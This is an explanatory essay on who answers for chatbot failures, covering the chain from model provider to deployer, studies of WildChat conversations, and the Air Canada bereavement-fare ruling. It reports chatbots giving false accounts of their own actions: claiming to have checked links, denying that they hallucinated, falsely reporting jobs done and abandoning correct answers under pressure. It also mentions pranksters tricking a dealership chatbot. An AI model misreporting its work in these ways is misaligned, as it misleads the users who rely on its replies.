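# Who is accountable when conversational AI systems fail their users

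## What a chatbot breakdown is and who could answer for it

A chatbot, or conversational AI system, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Shops, airlines, clinics and city governments use chatbots to deal with the public, and companies such as OpenAI and Google offer general-purpose ones to anyone. Their replies sometimes cause harm, ranging from a wasted minute to lost money, lost data or, in the most serious allegations, a death. Several parties may have contributed to such a failure: the company that developed the underlying model, the firm that configured it, the business that put it on a website, and the person who believed the answer. Deciding which of them has to explain the failure and make up for it is both a legal and an ethical question.

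Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is to follow a given text. The model adds a likely token and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers improve these predictions by training the model on trillions of tokens and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights), but the results are still predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a blank after "my friend Mr.", where a surname must follow and "Smith" is the best guess, though nobody can tell which name is right.

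A guess of this kind reads as fluently as a well-supported fact. When it is false, researchers call it a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes how researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem partly to the tests developers use to evaluate their models. Like multiple-choice exams, most of these tests reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance.

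### Breakdown and repair

A breakdown is a point at which a conversation with an AI system fails its user, whether or not anyone notices. Repair means noticing the breakdown, saying what went wrong and putting it right. Between people, much of this work falls to the speaker. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) write that listeners expect someone who states a fact to defend it against reasonable challenge, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. They find that advanced chatbots behave this way to an impressive degree. But if the user has already spent money because of the first answer, a retraction is only part of the repair, which also requires someone with the authority to refund the money.

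Chatbot breakdowns come in four kinds. The simplest is wrong information, such as a false opening time. The second is a misunderstanding, in which the reply may be true but answers the wrong question. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* gives the example of a user who has five friends coming to dinner and gets a lasagne recipe for two. The third is a harmful reply, which can also consist of true statements. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice's Broom* reports that in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa, which within days was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders. The fourth is an unwanted action, such as ordering socks when the user asked for chocolate. Such actions have become more common as developers connect chatbots to tools that place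 orders or change files.

Promises are harder to classify. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study replies such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that cannot run again until the user sends another message. Because the chatbot takes no action, such a promise is best treated as wrong information about the future.

### The chain of parties

An invented example shows who might answer for a breakdown. An online furniture shop wants a chatbot to serve customers at night. The shop is the deployer, the business or public body that uses a chatbot to serve its own customers or citizens. It hires a vendor, a firm that builds or configures chatbots, and the vendor pays for access to a language model from a model provider, the company that develops it. The vendor writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that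 customers do not see. In it, the vendor tells the model to give short, definite answers. The shop supplies its policy pages, including an old one it forgot to delete.

A customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the shop takes back made-to-order sofas. The chatbot replies that it does, within sixty days and with free collection, but the shop stopped accepting such returns a year ago. The customer buys a sofa, finds that it does not fit through the door, and the shop refuses to take it back. The same reply also harms the shop's former delivery firm, a third party that never used the chatbot, by falsely stating that the firm lost its licence for theft.

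| Party | Knows | Controls | Can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained and tested the model; nothing of the shop's rules | The model, its updates, the terms of access | Its test results and the dates of updates |
| Vendor | The system prompt and settings; perhaps not that a policy page is out of date | The prompt, the link to the shop's documents, testing before launch | What it tested, if it kept records |
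| Deployer (the shop) | Its real returns policy; often not the vendor's instructions | Whether to use a chatbot, for which questions, with what human backup; refunds | Its policy, and the conversation if someone stored it |
| User | The question, the reply and the purchase that followed | Whether to check the reply or complain | A screenshot, if the user took one |
| Third party | That the statement is false, once it hears of it | Nothing in the system | Its licence, but not how many customers read the reply |

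Nobody in the table sees the whole system. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that several organisations in a chain can each add instructions to the system prompt while seeing only their own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when the parts are combined. The sofa reply is an example, since the old page, the instruction to be definite and the model's tendency to guess might each have been harmless alone. The same paper would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, which in this example points mainly to the shop and the vendor.

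The chain is often shorter. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question deals directly with OpenAI, which developed the model and runs the service.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Accountability means having to explain a failure and face consequences for it. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum to which the actor must answer. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022) applies this definition to automated decisions. For the shop, the forum could be the customer, a regulator, a court or a newspaper. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which usually depends on what they knew and could control. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to stop the conduct that causes it. Fault-based liability requires that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability covers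 harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness.

The three do not always occur together. A shop may refund the sofa out of goodwill without being liable, and a manufacturer may owe damages for a defect it was not to blame for. An accountability gap exists when, in practice, no party explains itself or makes amends.

Legal liability also varies along the chain from developer to user. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written by a group of barristers, set out how existing English law applies. Whittaker, a member of its expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that under the statement, careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable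 for uses it could not foresee. Strict product liability in England currently covers AI only when it is part of physical goods, so it probably does not cover a chatbot that is pure software.

### Why there might be nobody to blame

The best-known argument for a responsibility gap predates modern chatbots. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for events they could not control. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and is responsible for the result. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a person who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

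Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also cannot remove all such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. The building's operator had no more control than the manufacturer. So nobody can justly be blamed, and society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

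The argument fits chatbots only in part. The weights of most deployed models stay fixed during a conversation and change when the provider issues an update, so a model has usually not learned anything on its own between its release and a failure. Nobody can foresee each particular reply, but foreseeing the kind of failure may be enough for blame. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warning of their dangers. Critics whom Löhr cites go further and regard such cases as plain accidents, for which nobody should expect to find someone to blame.

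Vendors can predict some breakdowns before launch. Whether a chatbot can keep a promise to call back tomorrow depends on its tools and settings, which the vendor can inspect. Tang and colleagues gave several models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. With no tools and no information about what they could do, four small models with publicly downloadable weights made an impossible promise or falsely reported that the job was done in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's more capable models, did so in 4.4%, though it also judged the replies. Adding a short statement of the system's limits to the prompt cut the small models' failures nearly in half. These results show that a vendor could find and reduce the problem. The researchers found almost no such requests in real chat logs and wrote more than half of the test requests from templates, so the figures don't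 measure how often users encounter these failures.

A second argument is that accountability can fail even when people still control the system, because that control is divided among them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies to machine learning. One is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to attribute responsibility to any of them. The others are treating "bugs" as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and terms of service that let companies own software without answering for it. For language models, *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the result as "mutual deflection", in which each party plays down its own share by pointing to the system's complexity. The furniture shop can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame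 the model, and the model provider can blame the shop's old policy page. Yet *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) holds that these barriers need not be inherent in software. They come from how companies produce software and how institutions adopt it, so contracts and laws could lower them.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human with little control over a technology can take the blame when it fails and so protect its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a vital tank. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, although Uber's software had misclassified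 the pedestrian and the car's own automatic braking was off. This does not always happen. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its manufacturer was blamed after months of inquiry.

Elish writes about trained operators and public blame, not legal liability. But a customer who reads "AI can make mistakes, check important information" under a chat window is in a similar position to those operators, because the customer is told to check the answers without being given the means to do it. Elish also notes that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

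### Who speaks when a chatbot makes a promise

Löhr argues that there is a gap peculiar to conversation. A person who makes a promise owes something to the listener in particular, and a person who states a fact owes that listener the truth. When a chatbot produces the same words, it is unclear who has these obligations. One common answer is the proxy view, on which the company speaks through the chatbot. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, and he is responsible for the request. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also discuss people using AI systems to make assertions by proxy.

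Löhr accepts the proxy view for purchases. If Amazon's assistant orders socks instead of chocolate, Amazon owes the apology. But if an assistant that is still learning its owner's habits wrongly reports that the sun is shining, resentment towards Amazon seems misplaced, and there is no one else to resent. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to the chatbot itself or deny that its output is speech, and prefers the first option. Williams and Bayne find the proxy view most plausible when an organisation deploys a chatbot and endorses whatever it produces. They find it much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no obvious principal. Even in the first case, they doubt that the view captures how much freedom a chatbot has in choosing its words.

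This difficulty looks small for the furniture shop, because the sofa buyer wants money back and, unlike owners of Löhr's hypothetical assistant, had no manual warning of about a year of mistakes. English law probably takes the buyer's side on this point. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that a court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a business's own website as made by or for that business. Someone who only passes on text labelled as AI output, without taking a view on whether it is true, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. These are predictions because, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes, no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf.

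The same problem arises when a chatbot apologises while trying to repair a breakdown. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots lack the kind of agency an apology requires. If so, a chatbot's "I apologise for the confusion" commits nobody to anything until the deployer backs it.

### The deployer's choice and the cost of enforcing it

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that a business should answer for its chatbot as it would for a human agent, because it chooses to deploy the chatbot and saves money by doing so. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing staff with software, since they could avoid responsibility for the software in a way they never could for staff. They accept that this would make some uses of AI unprofitable. The comparison with human agents is a moral one and only partly holds in law. In England, an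 employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs without being at fault, but the taskforce's statement rules this out for an AI system because it is not a legal person. The claimant has to show that the business itself was careless, or that the chatbot spoke on its behalf.

The choice to deploy is a good answer to Matthias, because the shop could predict wrong replies, even if it could not predict the sofa reply, and it decided which questions to leave to the chatbot. On this view, somebody is responsible in most cases involving a deployer, but there is no practical way to make them answer for it. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that a claim over a chatbot's careless misstatement may not be worth litigating. Negligence would also be hard to prove. The taskforce would look for it in decisions about design, testing and deployment, but the vendor and the shop hold any records of those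 decisions. The Stanford Law School essay says accountability fails when ownership is diffuse, evidence is lost and redress is undefined. The delivery firm is worse off than the customer because it has no contract with anyone in the chain and may not know about the reply.

Enforcement can be examined case by case, with five questions:

1. Who erred? This covers whoever made the wrong reply possible, by training, configuring, supplying documents or deciding to deploy. For the sofa it is at least the shop and the vendor.
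2. Who noticed? The customer did, and only when the shop refused the return. An error that nobody notices never reaches the remaining questions.
3. Who had to check? A warning under the chat window gives the task to the user, while a duty to test gives it to the vendor or deployer.
4. Who paid? Until someone refunds the price, the customer has paid for the error with an unusable sofa.
5. What did redress cost? Redress is whatever the harmed person gets, whether a correction, a refund, damages or a court order. Its cost includes fees, hours, and the effort of finding out whom to ask.

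## What a million ChatGPT conversations show about who repairs errors

WildChat, a public collection of 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT, includes breakdowns that users never complained about, which court cases and newspaper reports leave out. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 through a public web page where it paid for visitors to use ChatGPT. Visitors needed no account but had to consent to recording before each conversation. About three quarters of the conversations used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo model, and the rest used GPT-4.

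Two studies use the collection to examine repair. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often users let a failure pass without comment. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, looks at users who notice an error and keep pressing the chatbot about it.

### Failures that users do not report

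Potts and Sudhof began with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat. They removed requests that ChatGPT had refused at once, sexually explicit requests, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and conversations too unclear to classify. They then drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Judging a single conversation could take a person a lot of research, because users asked about faulty code, hard analytical problems and details of pop culture. The researchers therefore read a small sample themselves to work out the categories, and had AI models do the labelling.

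Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as the user expressing frustration or the chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then used only the tags to classify whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had shown it. This method gave more consistent results than reading the conversations directly. On 10,000 test conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether there was a failure in 94% of cases when they used the tags and 86% when they used the text.

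Opus found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Users objected openly in 12%, and 9% were mixed. Potts and Sudhof sort the unreported failures into eight categories, and one conversation can belong to several. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) applies the same categories to a later and larger release of WildChat.

| Category | What happens |
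|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves abruptly and without explanation |
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither side remarks on it |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The replies move away from what the user asked for, suddenly or over several messages |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same reply |
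| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot contradicts an earlier reply without acknowledging the change |
| Partial recovery | The user or the chatbot identifies the problem, but the chatbot fixes only part of it |
| Mystery failure | Something went wrong, but no signal shows what |

Walkaways, silent mismatches and confidence traps were the most common types of failure, and each outnumbered all openly reported failures combined. Only ten conversations were mystery failures.

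Users who stop writing did not necessarily believe the answer. They may have given up, found the answer elsewhere or got enough from the reply. In addition, 63% of the sampled conversations (coincidentally the same as the failure rate) contain only one user message, so there was no later message in which the user could object. Among conversations with more than one user message, the unreported share falls to 50%, which is a better estimate of how often people leave a failure unreported when they have a chance to mention it.

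The failure rate includes replies that were true but missed the point, so it does not mean that 63% of conversations contained a false answer. Potts and Sudhof checked the labels by comparing two AI models, which shows that the labels are consistent but not that they are correct.

Even so, complaints are a poor guide to where a chatbot fails. Potts and Sudhof calculate that a company watching only for complaints, corrections and other open signs of trouble would catch 12% of failures. A system that calls in a human when the user objects would have the same weakness. Open complaints were most typical of software development, where many users are experts and can test an answer by running the code. In creative writing, the typical failure was a mismatch that the user did not point out.

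### What newer models change

The models in WildChat are old, so Potts and Sudhof also gave the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations to four newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The original replies had failed in 41.7% of cases and the new ones failed in under 10%, although Opus graded all the replies, including its own. Most of the remaining failures again counted as unreported, but this was almost inevitable because the users had written their only message years before the new replies existed. The experiment is good evidence that newer models fail less often on the questions people asked in 2023 and 2024, but it cannot show whether today's users complain more.

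Some weaknesses declined more slowly than others. The AI graders marked 39.5% of the original replies as going ahead without a clarifying question, compared with 21.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies. Silent assumptions about what the user meant fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, and wandering off topic fell from 3.7% to zero. The share of replies that delivered more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

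Users often want an immediate answer, so many of these replies did no harm. But when a chatbot guesses at an unclear request, the user has to notice if the guess is wrong, as with Löhr's lasagne recipe for two. The chatbot would have taken on that work by asking a question first.

### What users do when they notice an error

Erdal looked for conversations in which a user disputes an error and still treats it as unresolved after the chatbot's next reply. Erdal first narrowed the dataset to 97,729 English conversations with at least six messages, no computer code and few offensive messages. Erdal then searched these for user messages that opened with words such as "no" or "actually" or called something "wrong", and for conversations in which ChatGPT apologised twice in a row. After reading the matches, Erdal selected 24 conversations, six of which the thesis analyses line by line. Because Erdal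 was looking for instructive examples, the count of 24 is weak evidence of how often users dispute errors.

In one of the six, a user asked ChatGPT to describe the asteroid Perdix. The reply, almost 300 words long, began by giving the asteroid's catalogue number as 11195. The user wrote back, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?", and ChatGPT apologised and agreed. The user then asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" ChatGPT denied it and blamed "an error in the information provided". When the user insisted, it replied that it could not hallucinate because it has no human sensations. The user asked where the wrong information had come from, and ChatGPT suggested that it might have confused two pieces of information. The user then dropped the matter and asked for an overview of "Perdix (8758)", including the number in the request.

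This exchange contains two of the four practices Erdal describes. The user's correction is a *counterinforming*, a message showing that the user knows something incompatible with the reply. The user softened it by phrasing it as a question, which left open the possibility that the user was mistaken. Other users were blunter. When ChatGPT kept misidentifying a hymn, one user withheld the right title and said only that each answer was wrong, which made ChatGPT guess again.

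Erdal calls "Did you hallucinate?" an *ascriptive B-event question*. The user proposes a reason for the other party's behaviour and asks for confirmation. In human conversation, only the other party would know that reason.

In a *known-answer request*, the user tests the chatbot by asking for something they already have. One user asked for ancient Greek texts about the crowning of Olympic athletes and received a quotation from the travel writer Pausanias with a working link. The linked page described temple sculptures and did not contain the quoted lines. When the user reported this, ChatGPT gave the same quotation again, slightly longer. The user then asked for the full text of the passage, which was already on the linked page. ChatGPT produced an even longer version of the wrong text, and the user sent no more messages.

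The last practice is the *direct complaint*. The thesis takes its title from one, written by a user who had received three dead links to a laptop maker's support page. The user calls ChatGPT both "a robot" and "mister", treating it as a faulty tool and as someone who can be told off.

The most extensive repair occurs in a conversation about Nancy B., a Canadian patient who won the right to refuse further treatment. Across two conversations, ChatGPT described her as a woman sterilised without her consent, a girl whose parents refused blood transfusions for her, and a woman in a vegetative state. Two short corrections from the user did not help. After the second, ChatGPT replied "You are correct" and then contradicted the correction. The user then pasted in 175 words from an authoritative account of the case, and ChatGPT paraphrased them. This repair succeeded because the user already had the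 right answer and supplied nearly all of it, but ChatGPT's next paragraph revived a false claim that her parents had opposed her decision.

### Apologies and explanations with nobody behind them

After the complaint about the dead links, ChatGPT apologised and added that the link might have changed "since I last checked", but it had never checked a link. The model had guessed the web addresses, and it produced an apology with a reason because that is a likely continuation of a complaint. Erdal calls this *performative accountability*. The chatbot responds to a demand for an explanation as a responsible person would, but cannot verify that the explanation is true.

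A model of this kind keeps no record of why it produced an earlier reply. When the user asks for a reason, it generates an explanation from only its training and the text of the conversation, by the same process that produced the error. The explanation may be right, and confusing two catalogue numbers is a reasonable guess about what went wrong with Perdix. But the user cannot tell a reasonable guess from a false claim to have checked a web page, because ChatGPT states both with the same confidence.

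Even an accurate explanation from the chatbot would not amount to accountability, because the chatbot faces no consequences. Its admission of fault does not oblige anyone at OpenAI to look into the error, and it does not correct the answer the next user will get. Likewise, a chatbot's promise of compensation has no force unless a company honours it or a court enforces it.

Erdal argues that these apologies can also mislead, because they strengthen the user's impression that ChatGPT is a competent partner that made a slip. When users challenged ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, its stock replies stopped making sense, which revealed its limits. ChatGPT's replies still make sense, so the user has less reason to give up on it. This is plausible, but the logs give it only weak support. The user with the dead links did not react to the excuse, and the Perdix user disputed ChatGPT's first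 explanations before dropping the matter.

### Whether asking again produces a correction

The users in the thesis could recognise the errors because they knew the answer or could look it up. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still ask whether the chatbot is sure. Erdal recounts a test by Pütz and Esposito in which ChatGPT wrongly denied that 9791 is prime. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and said that 9791 was prime. When asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and returned to the wrong answer.

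In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested this kind of exchange by giving five models 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unanswerable ones. One of the unanswerable problems describes 16 rows with minus six crayons in each and asks how many crayons there are. Claude multiplied the two numbers and answered −96, when it should have said that the question cannot be answered.

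The researchers then continued every exchange in three separate ways. In one they asked "Are you sure?", in another they repeated the model's answer and asked whether it was correct, and in the third they asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", though 36 was never the right answer to any problem. The ranges below cover these follow-ups.

| Model | Unanswerable problems recognised at first | Correct answers to solvable problems kept after the follow-up | Wrong answers to unanswerable problems corrected after the follow-up |
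|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% or more | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 97% or more | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% when the user proposed 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 18% | 57–69% | 45–52% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 63–92% | about 20–30% |

All five models solved at least 85% of the solvable problems, but none recognised half of the unanswerable ones. After a follow-up, GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept most of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected about half of its wrong answers to unanswerable problems, but also gave up 31% to 43% of its correct answers to solvable ones. Mistral's responses depended heavily on how the follow-up was worded. It kept 92% of its correct answers when the follow-up repeated them, but only about 63% after a bare "Are you sure?" or a follow-up that suggested 36.

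Claude kept its answers to solvable problems stable and made a fair number of corrections, until the user proposed a wrong answer. It then replaced many of its wrong answers to unanswerable problems with new wrong ones. Only GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt 36.

A firm reply from GPT-4o and a changed reply from DeepSeek are both weak evidence about the truth. To interpret them, users would have to know how each model reacts to doubt, and Lachenmaier and colleagues think few do. Between 42% (Phi-4) and 70% (Claude) of the wrong answers to unanswerable problems mentioned the difficulty before giving a number anyway, which could have warned an attentive reader. These percentages are rough because they come from an automatic classifier that was right about three-quarters of the time.

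The experiment covers one narrow task. The researchers told the models to mark a final answer, which may have encouraged them to produce a number when refusing would have been better. Some of the models already had successors when the paper appeared, so its percentages should not be applied to current systems. Models that all did well on the solvable problems still showed large differences, and these are more likely to last because ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal them.

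In conversations about distress or guilt, the breakdown may be a reply that leaves the user feeling dismissed, which has no agreed correction as a maths error does. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who discussed morally difficult situations with widely used chatbots and became more hostile and evasive as the conversation went on. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but breakdowns became more likely as emotions rose. The chatbots sometimes sympathised when they needed to object, and sometimes moralised instead of sympathising. Because the simulated users were designed to be difficult, the study shows ways that long conversations can go wrong but does not measure how often this happens.

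Models are better at recognising such a breakdown than at repairing it. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 21 scripted conversations containing a rupture, the psychotherapists' term for strain in the working relationship. The models were good at naming the type of rupture, but the 22 mental health experts in the study rated the models' proposed replies as only moderately effective, partly because the replies moved too quickly to solving the problem.

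Lee and colleagues also describe how responsibility for a chatbot's words has changed. Earlier mental health chatbots such as Woebot chose from replies written in advance. When a reply didn't fit, the user could see that it was irrelevant, and the clinicians who had written the script were responsible for it. A language model generates replies that no clinician has reviewed, so there is no scriptwriter to hold responsible when one doesn't fit. The misfit is also harder to notice because the reply is fluent.

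### What errors cost the user

WildChat's timestamps show roughly how long users spend repairing errors. In the Perdix conversation, ChatGPT accepted the right number 53 seconds after its first reply, and the user then spent about two and a half minutes trying to find out what had gone wrong. The three corrections in the Nancy B. conversation took about four minutes. The user who opened the Pausanias page needed about three minutes to check it, report the missing lines and receive the next reply.

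These intervals include the time ChatGPT took to write and leave out whatever users did after they closed the page. Erdal also selected these conversations because the trouble continued, so they can't be used to estimate an average. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, describes a teacher who spent 25 minutes trying to get ChatGPT to extract clean text from a PDF, but an anecdote can't establish an average either.

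Users had to repair misunderstandings with machines before language models. Erdal cites a study by Stommel and colleagues in which a robot called Pepper interviewed elderly people about their health. In 36 interviews there were more than 300 misunderstandings, and the participants dealt with most of them by repeating or rephrasing their answers. One participant answered "ten", which the robot first missed and then took for zero. The participant finally settled for "nine" to move on, so the repair took some effort and left a wrong answer in the survey.

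The claim that users bear the burden of errors is well supported, at least for the work of repairing them. In the conversations Erdal analyses, the user found the error, supplied the evidence or looked for it elsewhere, and decided when to stop. Newer models probably reduce this work, because they fail less often and, as Erdal notes, many can now search the web, which should make dead links rarer. They may also give users less reason to check, but none of these studies measured that.

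The logs contain no evidence about money. WildChat's users paid nothing and were not customers of the institute, so they had little to claim back and perhaps less reason to persist than a paying customer. Many probably came to the page because they already knew Hugging Face, the machine learning site that hosted it, and may have been quicker than most people to suspect an error. Providers also lose something if disappointed users go elsewhere, but the logs do not show where users went after a walkaway.

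Potts and Sudhof's confidence trap rests on an AI grader's judgement that the chatbot was confidently wrong and that the user accepted it. Nobody asked the users what they believed or did next, so their wrong beliefs are inferred. Some consequences come to light outside the chat, where other people may bear them. In Tromsø, Norway, a municipal report meant to provide the factual basis for closing eight schools cited eleven sources that did not exist. Erdal reports that its writers later admitted relying on ChatGPT, and that press scrutiny and formal investigations followed.

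## Wrong policy advice from Air Canada and from New York City

In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a customer who had lost money by believing the airline's chatbot. Unlike WildChat's users, Moffatt had bought something from the company behind the chatbot and so had money to claim back. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, sets out the facts and reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

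### The reply and the refund request

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after travel.

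Moffatt booked the outward flight that day for $794.98 (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars) and the return flight five days later for $845.38. Moffatt also telephoned the airline on 11 November, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, a day before the flight home, so the request for the return ticket may have been in time even under the airline's own rule. The tribunal did not pursue this point. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails in December, and on 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline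 still would not compensate Moffatt for the loss.

Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt did not accept it. The airline later argued that the coupon should reduce the award. Rivers refused to deduct anything because the airline had no evidence that Moffatt had accepted the coupon.

### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that covers careless false statements. This type of claim suits chatbot errors because it can cover pure economic loss, meaning lost money with no injury or damage to property behind it. Ordinary negligence law often excludes such losses. The claimant has to prove five things, each as more likely than not:

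1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The same reasoning would cover most businesses that use chatbots to serve customers. It would not help the furniture shop's former delivery firm, which the shop's chatbot falsely accused of theft, because the firm was not a customer.

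There was little doubt that the reply was misleading, since it contradicted the linked page and the airline's representative had admitted the fault in writing. The airline mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have freed it from responsibility for what its human staff told customers. Rivers noted that Air Canada gave no reason for the argument and read it as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. News reports often attribute that suggestion to Air Canada, but the wording is the tribunal's.

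Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. This reasoning avoids the philosophers' question of whether a company speaks through its chatbot. Similarly, a company that publishes a false price list is responsible for it, and nobody needs to decide whether the list counts as an assertion.

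The finding of negligence is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he had no evidence about how the airline had built, tested or updated it. He relied on the contradiction between the chatbot's reply and the page, and on the airline's failure to explain it. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer commenting on the ruling, regrets this gap. He suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by describing how it had trained and tested the chatbot and arguing that the error was not due to carelessness. He expects later cases to depend on such evidence.

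Only the airline and any vendor it used would have had that evidence, so Moffatt could not have supplied it. In practice, the tribunal expected the company to explain the error once the customer had shown it. If other courts do the same, fault-based liability will work for customers who have only a screenshot. Few customers will be able to prove what went wrong inside the system if courts require that instead.

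### Why the customer did not have to check

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the page titled "Bereavement travel" was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other was not, so it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot.

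The airline's argument has some merit, because the correct page was one click away and Moffatt was about to spend several hundred dollars. But the link was on the words "bereavement fares" and seemed to lead to further detail, so a customer who already had a clear answer had little reason to suspect that the page would contradict it. A customer who did click would have found two conflicting rules from the same company, with no way to tell which one the airline would apply.

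Checking also takes much less work for the company than for its customers. Air Canada could compare the chatbot's statements with its policy once and correct the error for everybody, whereas under the airline's argument every customer would have to check every reply. Customers would gain little from the chatbot, since they would still have to find and read the policy pages.

The requirement of reasonable reliance still protects businesses from some claims. In December 2023, pranksters tricked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell vehicles for a dollar. They would have trouble showing that they reasonably believed the offer was real. A customer who had read the bereavement page before booking would also have had a weaker case than Moffatt, who had no warning that the reply was wrong.

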